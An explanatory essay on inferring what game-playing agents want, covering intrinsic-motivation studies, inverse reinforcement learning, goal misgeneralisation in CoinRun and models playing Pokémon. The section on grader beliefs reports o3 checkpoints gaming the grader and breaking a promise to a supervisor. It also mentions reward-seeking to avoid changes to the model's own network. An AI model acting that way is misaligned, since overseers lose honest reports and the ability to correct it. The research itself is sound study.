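In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) compared agents with recordings of people playing *Breakout*, *Seaquest*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and a wood-chopping task in *Minecraft*. They used up to seven agents per game, including one that did nothing, one that acted at random, one trained on the score and several driven by curiosity. They shrank every screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four shades of grey. An agent's "human similarity" was the number of these images that both it and the people had seen, divided by the number that either had seen.

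The table shows how strongly this similarity correlated with the game's own reward and with the three measures.

| Game | Game reward | Entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| *Seaquest* | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| *Minecraft* | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All four together | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

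Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic objectives over game rewards for building agents that behave like people. They write that all three intrinsic objectives correlate more strongly with human similarity than the game reward does, but the correlation for empowerment was slightly lower, at 0.66 against 0.67. In *Minecraft*, the game reward had a stronger correlation than all three. The correlations for single games are based on only five or seven agents, so they are mainly useful for exploratory analysis. With a different measure of similarity, the overall correlation for the game reward fell to 0.26, while those for the three objectives stayed between 0.66 and 0.77, which supports the recommendation.

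The measure of "human similarity" is the weaker point, because it compares images and ignores the players' actions and their order. In *Seaquest*, the random agent overlapped with people by 0.31 per cent, about twice as much as the agent trained on the score. The highest overlap in any game was 3.5 per cent, partly because each Atari agent played 100 million frames and the human recordings had about 250,000. Nobody knows what instructions the human players had received.

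The result for information gain also depends on the formula. The researchers counted each distinct transition once, reasoning that a player learns little from seeing it again in a nearly deterministic game. When they used the same formula but counted every repetition, the correlation with human similarity fell from 0.79 to −0.36. Two other formulas gave 0.84.

### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

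Crafter is a simpler game similar to *Minecraft*, in which players gather food, fight monsters and make tools. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play it for up to 20 minutes. The players watched a video about the controls but received no goal or score. The researchers counted how many of the game's "achievements", such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, each player reached.

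They also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each, more than 300 times as many actions as the average adult took. One kind received rewards based on entropy, another on information gain, and the third for the achievements. All the agents received labels such as "tree" or "stone" for what was around them, so they didn't have to interpret pixels.

Adults explored more than both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent on every measure. The agents rewarded for information gain did about as well as the children, except that they covered less of the map. Adults who reached more achievements also had higher entropy, information gain and empowerment. In children, achievements correlated with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain, perhaps because children tried many actions that had no effect. The preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*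 (2025), had reported consistent correlations only for entropy and empowerment, without noting an exception for information gain in adults.

Lidayan and colleagues think the gap between adults and agents suggests that people have more effective forms of intrinsic motivation. Prior knowledge could also explain the gap, since adults know what a pickaxe is for. No agent had a reward for empowerment, because calculating empowerment at this scale takes too much computing, so the study can't show whether such a reward would help.

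The correlations are also less surprising than they look, because the researchers defined a state mostly by what the player was facing and carrying. Someone who makes a pickaxe and mines coal with it will pass through more states, which tends to raise their entropy. Passing through more states also tends to raise total empowerment, which is a sum over states. A player who only wanted to make tools would therefore score highly on both measures without trying to increase either.

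### Objects that lead to more objects

The largest study of human players used *Little Alchemy 2*, a game that starts with water, fire, earth and air. Players combine two elements at a time, and some combinations create new elements, up to 720 in all. Fire and earth make lava, for example. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 4.7 million combinations that 29,493 people had tried without any outside reward.

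Empowerment here means the number of new elements an element can help make. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to one. Players don't know these numbers, so the researchers used networks trained on word meanings and parts of the game to estimate what common sense would suggest. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have chosen.

Players preferred combinations likely to produce useful elements (a regression weight of 0.38) and, to a lesser extent, elements they had seldom used (0.22). They were also more likely to keep playing after making an element with many uses. However, a combination that fails can't be empowering, so some of the preference for useful elements could be a preference for combinations that work. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failed choices with failed ones, the weight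 for empowerment was 0.08. This suggests a smaller effect than the main result, although the check also calculated empowerment differently.

The researchers then made two simpler versions and recruited nearly 100 people for each. Both had the same rules, but one kept the pictures and names while the other scrambled the pictures and used nonsense names such as "Vode" and "Nank". The weight for empowerment was 0.30 in the version with real names and −0.05 in the scrambled version, where only the preference for seldom-used elements remained. Players of the scrambled version also gave up sooner, after 159 combinations on average instead of 466. These people earned money for new elements, so the experiment does not show how people would play the scrambled game for fun.

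The studies may disagree partly because people can look for useful objects only if they can guess what will be useful. Modirshanechi's participants saw images in an arbitrary order, so they had little to guide them except how often they had seen each one. The three studies of games also calculate empowerment in different ways, which makes their rankings hard to compare.

*Little Alchemy 2* also had a single designer, who decided how many uses each element would have. Brändle and colleagues defend their choice of game by pointing out that designers generally fit games to people's intuitions. That makes such games good for studying intuitions, but it also means players' expectations worked partly because the designer shared them.

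### Why people play

These measures leave out some of the reasons psychologists give for why people play games. Malone asked schoolchildren which computer games they preferred, and the feature that correlated most strongly with preference was whether a game had a goal. He divided the appeal of games into challenge, fantasy and curiosity. In *Breakout*, the bricks show players the goal and their progress towards it, whereas a curious agent gets only a series of patterns that are hard to predict.

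Curiosity also means something different for these agents than for people. Malone thought that people are most curious when they know enough to form expectations and those expectations sometimes fail, so a game should be neither too simple nor too complicated. A reward for prediction error has no such middle point, because it always favors what is less predictable. Learning progress, the idea that people seek out whatever they are getting better at predicting, is a closer match. According to *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, this idea implies that people should turn away from anything that offers no opportunity to learn. Modirshanechi's participants often did not turn away in such cases.

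According to Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, people do an activity for its own sake when it satisfies their needs for competence, autonomy and connection with others. Burda and colleagues cite Ryan and Deci but equate intrinsic motivation with curiosity, which is much narrower. Empowerment comes closer to competence and autonomy because it measures how much difference a player's choices make. But it can be high when a player feels lost, and none of the three measures accounts for playing to spend time with a friend.

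People also invent goals. Lidayan and colleagues cite the psychologists Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, who argue that children at play readily take on arbitrary goals and unnecessary effort. A child might decide to hop all the way home, which is slower than walking and teaches them nothing new about the route. Chu and Schulz suggest that invented problems help people come up with new ideas and plans.

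The Crafter study offers a little evidence about such goals. Some players talked to themselves, and the researchers used ChatGPT to classify their remarks. About 21 per cent of the children's remarks expressed a goal, such as "I need meat!", compared with 10 per cent of the adults'. Children who expressed goals more often also reached more achievements, with a correlation of 0.80 across only ten children. The researchers note that children who were keener to explore may have talked more about their goals.

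### Predicting behaviour without knowing the motive

A supermarket customer who only wants milk may walk past nearly every shelf because the manager has put the milk at the back. An objective such as "pass as many shelves as possible" would predict the route well, even though it isn't the customer's goal. Similarly, a player who wants to reach the last level will see many new things on the way because the designer put them there, so the high entropy is a consequence of pursuing the goal.

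Correlations often can't separate one possible motive from another, either. In the study by Matusch and colleagues, entropy and information gain correlated with each other at 0.95, so an agent that did well on one nearly always did well on the other. (There are also mathematical proofs that behaviour alone cannot fully identify the reward behind it.)

Researchers know a curious agent's training reward because they wrote it, but the reward's name can still mislead, since two quantities with the same name can favour quite different behaviour. In Crafter, the agents trained with the entropy reward reached lower entropy than the other trained agents. Their reward used the agent's detailed input, including variations that don't matter to a player, whereas the researchers measured entropy over what a player was facing and carrying.

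A designer could separate curiosity from the wish to finish a game by building a level with a dull route to the exit and a dead end that keeps producing new patterns. A surprise-seeking agent would tend to stay in the dead end, and a person who wanted to finish would presumably leave. Modirshanechi's task was similar. Participants who had found the 4-franc prize had no financial reason to explore further. They spent less time among the random images than those who had found the 2-franc prize, but some still went back.

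## What success can and cannot reveal about an agent's goals

A level with a dull exit and an interesting dead end can separate two motives, but only because someone has already thought of both. Computer scientists call the more general problem of inferring a player's goals from how it plays "inverse reinforcement learning". It starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward that would make that behaviour the best thing to do, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it.

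Usually, far too many rewards fit. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they worked out which rewards make a given way of behaving optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a player whose reward depends only on the state it is in. For every action $a$,

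$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for each state. $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states if the player behaves as observed, and $P_a$ contains the corresponding probabilities if it takes action $a$. $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total discounted reward the player can expect from each state onwards. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the observed action leads to states that are on average at least as good as those any other action would lead to.

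A reward of 0 everywhere is consistent with any behavior, because no other behavior would earn more. Several less trivial rewards can also fit the same behavior. Amin and Singh describe an agent on a grid that always takes a shortest route to square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y and pass through y when that adds no steps. Watching it for longer on this grid would not show which is true.

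### Two rewards for the same play

Suppose the key-and-door game has only three states: the player has no key, the player has the key, or the door is open and the game is over. The discount is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 0.9 times as much. Here are two possible rewards.

| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wait without the key | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up the key | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wait with the key | 0 | −0.1 |
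| Put the key back | 0 | −1 |
| Open the door | 1 | 0 |

A player with reward A and a player with reward B both do best by picking up the key and opening the door without delay, even though the table suggests that the first wants to open the door and the second likes picking up keys. For a player with reward A who already holds the key, opening the door now is worth 1, waiting a step first is worth 0.9, and putting the key back and fetching it again first is worth 0.81. With reward B, the same plans are worth 0, −0.1 and −0.19. Each plan is worth exactly 1 less, so their order stays the same.

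B comes from A by potential-based shaping, which adds the following amount to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any number for each state, except that it must be 0 where the game ends. In the example, it is 1 when the player has the key and 0 otherwise. One step adds an amount for arriving in a state, and the next step subtracts the same amount for leaving it. Over a whole game, these amounts cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same for every plan.

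Removing the door would not distinguish a player with reward A from one with reward B, because both would be indifferent to the key. With reward B, picking up the key earns 0.9, but the discounted penalty for holding it forever is also 0.9, and putting it straight back cancels the gain too.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based reward shaping never changes which behaviour is best. They also proved that no other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour without further assumptions about the environment. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a simulated cyclist that received a bonus for riding towards its goal but no penalty for riding away, and learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Potential-based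 shaping would have penalized it for the part of each circle that led away from the goal.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on the purpose of the inference. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a precise rule in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Observations are sufficient for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same observations also give the same answer for that purpose. Someone who wants a robot to play the key-and-door game well can therefore use either A or B, but the observations can't show whether the player values keys for their own sake.

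### A player who makes mistakes

So far the player has always chosen the best action for its reward. But the person in the original key-and-door game died once on the spikes, so an observer also has to guess how well that person turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the process that turns goals into actions a planner, and it includes all of a person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour that the planner and the reward produce together, and can't see either one directly.

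For any behaviour and any reward, some planner (a way of choosing actions given a reward) provably turns that reward into that behaviour. Suppose a person playing a game opens a door after making one wrong move. The person may want to open the door and have slipped once. They may also want the door to stay shut and choose the worst possible action for that goal nearly every time, or they may want nothing and simply act this way. Watching them play more levels can't rule out any of these explanations, because each can be made to fit whatever they do.

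The simplest story about what a person wants is not necessarily the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. By this measure, the story in which the person wants nothing is very simple, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic story has to describe human wishes and errors separately. The story with the opposite wish is about as simple as the realistic one, since it only reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner reverse it back. These comparisons depend on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that favours the realistic story, so the argument applies only to "reasonable" languages.

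An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which behaviour alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone has acted irrationally, which suggests that they share such assumptions. It is less clear that observers should apply them to a neural network. However, researchers have evidence beyond a network's behaviour, because they know which reward they trained it on and can examine its internal activity.

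### Learning more from different environments

If a player does choose well, watching it in several environments can reveal a lot about its goals. Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. The first makes no difference to behaviour in any environment. Adding a constant to every reward or changing the units is an example, and they regard the results as the same reward written differently. They also include a reward that is 0 everywhere, since it can never be ruled out. The second kind, such as whether the agent cares about square y, can show up in behaviour. An experimenter can test for it by putting up walls that make x far away and y close, and seeing where the agent goes.

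One result on inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, that its reward depends only on the state and varies between states, and that the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, which quickly identifies the best and the worst. The experimenter then compares each remaining state with a gamble between those two. A state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the agent is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best state and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. One environment can test many states at once, so about 21 environments are enough to find the values of 100 states to within 0.01.

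Real experimenters have much less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls on a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in estimating any square's value averaged more than 5, even in the best of many attempts.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that choose better actions more often but take every action some of the time, with a known degree of randomness. In a single environment, an observer can assign any value to each state and find exactly one reward function that fits both those values and the behaviour. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards, but the behaviour provides only 30 independent constraints on them.

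Two environments can be enough. Suppose two players have the same reward for each action in each state, but different discounts, $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$, or different probabilities of where actions lead, $T$ and $\tilde T$. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s')$$

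can hold for all states and actions only if at least one of the functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. When this is so, the two players' behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant, provided that any single reward fits both. Even the units are fixed, because the known degree of randomness shows how much a player prefers one action to another.

The missing door example shows why changing the discount can help distinguish rewards. The rewards in that example depend on where a step leads, so no change to the layout could distinguish A from B at a discount of 0.9. If the player's discount were 0.5, the discounted future penalty for holding the key would be only 0.1, and a player with reward B would pick it up for a net gain of 0.8. A player with reward A would still be indifferent to picking it up.

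But an observer has to know the discounts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a toy problem with two expert players in which every guess at their discounts yielded a reward that reproduced their behaviour. About 40 per cent of these rewards did badly on new tasks. Some preferences also stay hidden because the player can't act on them. A player who prefers sunshine to rain will behave like any other if no action in the game changes the weather. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a negative result about variables the player can't affect.

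The requirement that the reward stay the same is hard to meet for an agent trained on a game, because a second network trained with a different discount factor may not end up with the same goal as the first. It is easier to keep one trained network and change the game.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game made for testing learning agents, in the style of commercial games like *Sonic*. The agent starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, in which the agent earns a reward only for collecting the coin. Software can generate as many different levels as a researcher wants.

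Two descriptions of the agent's goal fit this design. One gives a point for first touching the coin, and the other for first reaching the right-hand end. An agent that finishes any training level gets the same point at practically the same moment under both. They differ only in the reward for reaching the end without the coin, or the coin without the end, and the designer's layout made both impossible. Skalse and colleagues note that rewards for impossible steps can take any value without affecting behaviour. Such rewards cannot affect training either, so however long training lasted, nothing in the reward signal favoured the coin over the right-hand end.

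Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles and enemies skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

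The agents still picked up many coins. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent ran past coins that weren't in its way, so the small difference may only mean that it was better at staying alive. A success rate is therefore weak evidence of a goal without an estimate of how often a player without that goal would succeed.

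Varying the training levels prevented the problem only if the coin's position varied too. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere.

"Go right" is also only a guess at what the agents had learned. They might have been heading for the wall at the end, so Langosco and colleagues made a version in which the agent could pass through it. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the network also contained a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training, and its estimate was highest just before the wall. The coin's visibility made no discernible difference to this estimate. The critic and the part of the network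 that chose the moves had thus learned different regularities, neither of which was based on the coin.

In another game in the study, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent put off opening the last chests and went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was carrying.

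A person would probably go for a coin in the middle of a level, because people know from other games that coins are worth having. Compared with that, the agents' behaviour looks like a mistake, though only relative to what the designer intended, and the designer had expressed that intention in levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end.

### The joey and the points

In the Atari game *Kangaroo*, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her captive joey at the top of the screen while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. A person who sees the joey will assume that the aim is to rescue it and that the monkeys are obstacles. The scoring makes this aim less clear because, as Blüml and colleagues describe it, the player earns points for reaching the joey but also for punching enemies and collecting fruit.

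An agent trained on the score has no incentive to rescue the joey beyond the points for doing so. If fighting monkeys on the lower floors earns more points for the time and risk involved, a well-trained agent will stay there and neglect the joey, and it may outscore a person who goes straight to the top. Unlike the CoinRun agents, it would have learned exactly what its reward favoured, but that reward would differ from the goal people see in the pictures.

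Armstrong and Mindermann mention a real case from the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. An agent found that it could get a high score by crashing round in circles, and it never finished the course.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Language models trained by reinforcement learning are in a similar position to the CoinRun agents. An automated grader scores their answers, and developers try to make it reward what users and developers want. As long as it does, a model that aims to satisfy the grader will give the same answers as one that aims to do what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished these two aims by changing what models believed the grader would reward.

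The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed this. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to imitate. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. The measure was

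$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{other party prefers } f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy's code had feature $f$, and $\operatorname{logit} R$ is the logarithm of $R/(1-R)$. If a copy used the feature 80 per cent of the time when the grader preferred it and 30 per cent when users did, the measure would be about 2.2. A positive value means that the model sided with the grader.

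The documents had to state both preferences. In early trials, they gave only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others shared it, so a model that wrote what the grader liked might have been trying to please users.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

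In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the two were reversed. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time in the first condition and 24 per cent in the second, while the late version did so 87 and 9 per cent of the time. Before it saw any documents, the late version had also broken its promise about 87 per cent of the time, so a supposed demand for honesty had hardly any effect when it came from the leadership and a very large one when it came from the grader.

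This experiment shows that the late version's honesty depended on what it believed would earn a reward. Its ordinary scores could not have revealed this, just as ordinary CoinRun scores could not reveal the agent's goal until researchers moved the coin. The experiment doesn't show why the model sought reward. A model may treat approval as an end in itself, or may seek it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further changes to its network. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition does not distinguish the two. Both kinds of model would follow the grader here, but they might act very differently once no grader could affect them.

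The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on some sets of tasks. A party the researchers didn't include might influence the model more than the grader does. The documents may also have changed other things about the model besides the intended belief. As a check, the researchers trained other models to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party but often failed for a model trained to please users, which still leaned towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

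### Goals as whatever predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of goals seems to make the search for a hidden reward unnecessary. People can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without knowing anything about its program. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. On his view, if treating something as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires reliably predicts its behaviour, it has those beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

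Dennett's view settles part of the problem. If reward A and reward B predict the same behaviour in every possible level, then on this view they describe one goal in two ways. The intentional stance also assumes that the player is more or less rational, which excludes the person who wants the door shut and always fails to shut it. Armstrong and Mindermann would answer that this is one of the assumptions that observation can't justify. Dennett could reply that good predictions justify it, but the strange stories predict the same behaviour just as well.

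CoinRun is a harder case because "it wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" predict the agent's behaviour equally well on the training levels. If goals are whatever best predicts behaviour on the levels that exist, the agent had both goals or neither until someone moved the coin. Requiring the prediction to cover levels that nobody has built gives the right answer, but then the agent's goal depends on what it would do in situations that nobody has tested.

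Langosco and colleagues tried a formal version of this approach on a small grid. They compared how probable a path would be if the agent were trying to reach some square with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule with no goal. A successful path in the original layout had a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from an agent with a goal, even though a memorised route would produce the same path. When the researchers moved the starting point, the memorised route got stuck, and the probability fell to about 7 per cent. An agent that went to the goal's old position after the goal had moved still got 99.99 per cent, because the method tests whether an agent is trying to reach any square, including the wrong one.

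Treating goals as predictions makes claims about them easier to test, but it doesn't reduce the number of situations that need testing. "It wants to go right" correctly predicted that the CoinRun agent would pass through the wall. But we can't tell from that description what the agent would do in a level that runs from right to left, with the coin and the wall on the left.

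## Agents in commercial games, on websites and in office software

Researchers could move the coin in CoinRun because they could edit the game's levels, but commercial games and office programs weren't made for research. Much of what people know about agents in them comes from watching the agents work. The best-known cases are public attempts at *Pokémon*, a series of role-playing games in which the player explores a region, catches creatures and trains them to fight. The player wins by collecting badges from eight gyms and then beating the region's champions. A person takes about 25 hours to do this in *Pokémon FireRed*.

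### Pokémon on a live stream

In early 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at *Pokémon Red*. The harness gave Claude text read from the console's memory, a navigation tool, a store of notes, and a second copy of Claude that criticised the notes. The blogger qingze reports in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that Claude still needed about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym.

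Joel Zhang, a developer unconnected with Google, started a similar stream in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and *Pokémon Blue*, a near-twin of *Red*. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes his harness, which used the console's memory to translate the screen into text and kept a map of every tile the player had seen, with its type and number of visits. The harness summarised the history every 100 turns. Every 25 turns another copy of Gemini looked for mistakes, and two more copies, with special prompts, planned routes and solved boulder-pushing puzzles. Zhang added the boulder helper after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in one cave by itself and then slowed down.

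Gemini finished *Pokémon* after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. A second run, with a slightly newer model and a harness that Zhang left unchanged, took 406.5 hours. For part of a run, Zhang removed the screenshots, and Gemini played about as well from the text alone. So the runs barely tested whether a model can play *Pokémon* from screenshots.

| Model | Game | What the harness supplied | Result |
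|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | *Red* | Text from memory, navigation tool, notes, critic | Near the third gym after about 35,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *Blue* | Text from memory, map, summaries, critic, two helpers | Finished in 813 hours, then in 406.5 |
| GPT-5 | *Red* | Screenshots, small map, goals, inventory | Finished in 6,470 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | *Red* | Screenshots, marked walkable tiles, notes, zoom, saved pictures | Finished in May 2026 |
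| Claude Fable 5 | *FireRed* | Screenshots, with no map or game data | Finished by June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | *FireRed* | Screenshots, with no map or game data | Finished by July 2026 |

The details of GPT-5's harness come from Mein-MMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week*. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports GPT-5's step count and the 18,184 steps that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had needed. But a step means something different in each project, because some harnesses let a model send several button presses at once. Hours aren't a much better measure, since they depend on how fast the company's servers respond.

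These runs also didn't settle which company had the better model. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* points out that both models were bad at reading the screen, but Gemini received more detailed labels and a text map. The post quotes with approval Zhang's answer when asked why Gemini had done so much better, "Better framework, in my opinion". A developer who tried Claude, Gemini and o3 in his own harness found that Claude misused its navigation tool because it couldn't tell what was on each tile. As *Research Notes* describes, he then let the models attach permanent labels to places on the map. This helped only a little, though Claude no longer forgot where it had seen the Pokémon Center, the building where players heal their teams.

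Later models had less help. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* that Fable 5 had beaten *FireRed* with "a minimal, vision-only harness", and OpenAI reported the same of GPT-5.6 Sol the following month. By late 2026, finishing an old *Pokémon* game no longer set a leading model apart, and observers had moved on to other games. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* puts the cost of finishing that puzzle game at $571. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that frontier models win over 90 per cent of games at the card game's easiest setting but at most 20 per cent at its hardest.

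### What the models already knew

*Pokémon* is one of the most thoroughly documented games, and the models' training data included guides to it. This sometimes helped a great deal. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* reports that an earlier Claude got stuck in one city, while the first Gemini run got past it because Gemini had learned in training that the way out was behind a small tree on the east side.

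Gemini's prior knowledge of the games also misled it. In *Blue*, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes, he wants an item called Tea. Gemini spent many hours looking for Tea in *Blue*, which doesn't contain it. For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as if it had never seen the game. It made fewer mistakes of this kind, though *Gemini 2.5* suggests that the instruction may also have kept the model from using some helpful knowledge.

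The blogger qingze tried to find out how much Fable 5 relied on what it remembered. The harness gave it one screenshot per turn, its own notes and a tool for pressing buttons. Only one of the nine well-known public harnesses that qingze examined showed the model nothing but screenshots. Fable 5 played a Chinese translation of *FireRed* and won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The prompt included an instruction in capital letters not to rely on memorised knowledge. Yet on turn 78 Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it should fetch "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city. The game didn't mention this item until 141 turns later, so Fable 5 could not have got the name from the screen.

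qingze then gave the same model and harness a fan-made game released in January 2026, in which the player joins the villains. Few guides to it can have been in the training data. qingze reports in *The Brave Wanderer* that Fable 5 got through about 40 to 60 minutes' worth of human play in 2,000 turns, compared with two and a half to three hours' worth in *FireRed*. It wrote 905 times that something was "blocked", compared with 264 times in *FireRed*, and 34 times it ran into dialogue it had already read, compared with 6. It updated its notes about equally often in both games. At one point it remarked on a Pokémon Center in front of it and walked past. About five hours later it was given an errand at the Center, and near the end of the run it was still guessing where the building was.

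This fits the idea that Fable 5 plays *FireRed* partly from memory, but it doesn't measure how much. qingze ran each game only once and concedes that the fan-made game opens with a much harder maze. Memory less easily explains another of qingze's runs, in which the same model spent 763 turns and three attempts failing to cross a single early route in *Pokémon Crystal*, a famous game with plenty of guides. qingze attributes this failure to a vaguer memory of *Crystal*, but the route may just be hard to read from the screen. qingze proposes a better experiment, which would keep the look and rules of *FireRed* but secretly rearrange its map. Like moving the coin, this would make the remembered solution wrong while leaving the player's other skills useful.

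There is also some evidence that agents can solve problems no guide could have covered. Zhang's harness delayed button presses, which trapped Gemini on a tile that a person could leave by pressing the buttons quickly. After four hours of failed attempts, Gemini used a move that flies the player to another town. *Gemini 2.5* notes that this trap can't occur in the ordinary game. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. The model could still have read about the first *Slay the Spire*, but not the solution to that challenge.

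### What one run can show

A single recorded run can prove that something is possible. For example, Fable 5 finished *FireRed* from screenshots, which proved that a language model can finish the game without a map. But one run can't show how often the same model would succeed, and it seldom shows why the model succeeded.

In *Pokémon Red*, Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor. Opus 4.6 played far more efficiently but got stuck for months in Victory Road, a cave where the player has to push boulders onto switches. Opus 4.7 got through the cave and finished the game. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* attributes this mainly to better vision, since Opus 4.7 could see the switches, which its predecessors apparently could not.

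A viewer who had followed the stream closely disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 often did see the switch, and sometimes even identified it as a possible switch, but then dismissed it as decoration. If so, the trouble was more with reasoning and memory than with sight. The harness had also changed, letting Opus 4.7 enlarge parts of the screen, save pictures and press more buttons per turn. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches a move for escaping from caves. Earlier versions had used that move when stuck and lost their progress each time. Nobody ran Opus 4.6 with the new harness, so the effects of the better model, the better tools and the luck can't be separated.

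It can even be unclear which system deserves the credit. In September 2026 a developer announced that Jev, a decision model that isn't a language model, had beaten *Pokémon Red* in under a week. According to *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026), Jev picked from a list of options, and Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. The project's own page, Mathiesen's *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, includes an advertisement for software that guides users through products, which jokes that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". Choosing which options to list is also part of playing the game.

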